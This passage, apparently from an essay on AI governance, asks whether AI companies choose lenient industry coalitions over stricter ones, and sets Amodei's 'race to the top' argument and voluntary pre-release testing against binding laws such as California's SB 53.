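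Both corrections concerned rules that were too strict or unclear for open developers. It is harder to find a case where pressure from one group made a company on the other side test a model more thoroughly. Amodei thinks competition can do this through a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Anthropic published its framework first and others followed, which fits his account, but governments also asked for frameworks at Seoul.

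The less hopeful reading is that companies can choose whichever group demands least, and that joining an open coalition lets them claim to support responsible AI while taking on few obligations. A company can join the AI Alliance without accepting any duties for its own products, whereas the Frontier Model Forum requires safety reviews. IBM and Mistral did not join the Forum, and neither is among the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined.

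Other companies do not fit the pattern. Meta joined the Forum when it could have stayed only in the AI Alliance, and Nvidia published a framework without belonging to the Forum. Meta then refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025, while IBM and Mistral signed. No public case shows a company rejecting strict terms because an easier group was available, which is the evidence needed to prove that companies choose groups for their easier terms. Many companies have also joined several groups at once.

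Closed developers can also choose easier terms on their own. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, but the testing was voluntary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Uniting the groups would not answer that objection, since a united group could also agree on weak rules. Laws leave companies much less choice. California's SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, whichever groups it has joined.
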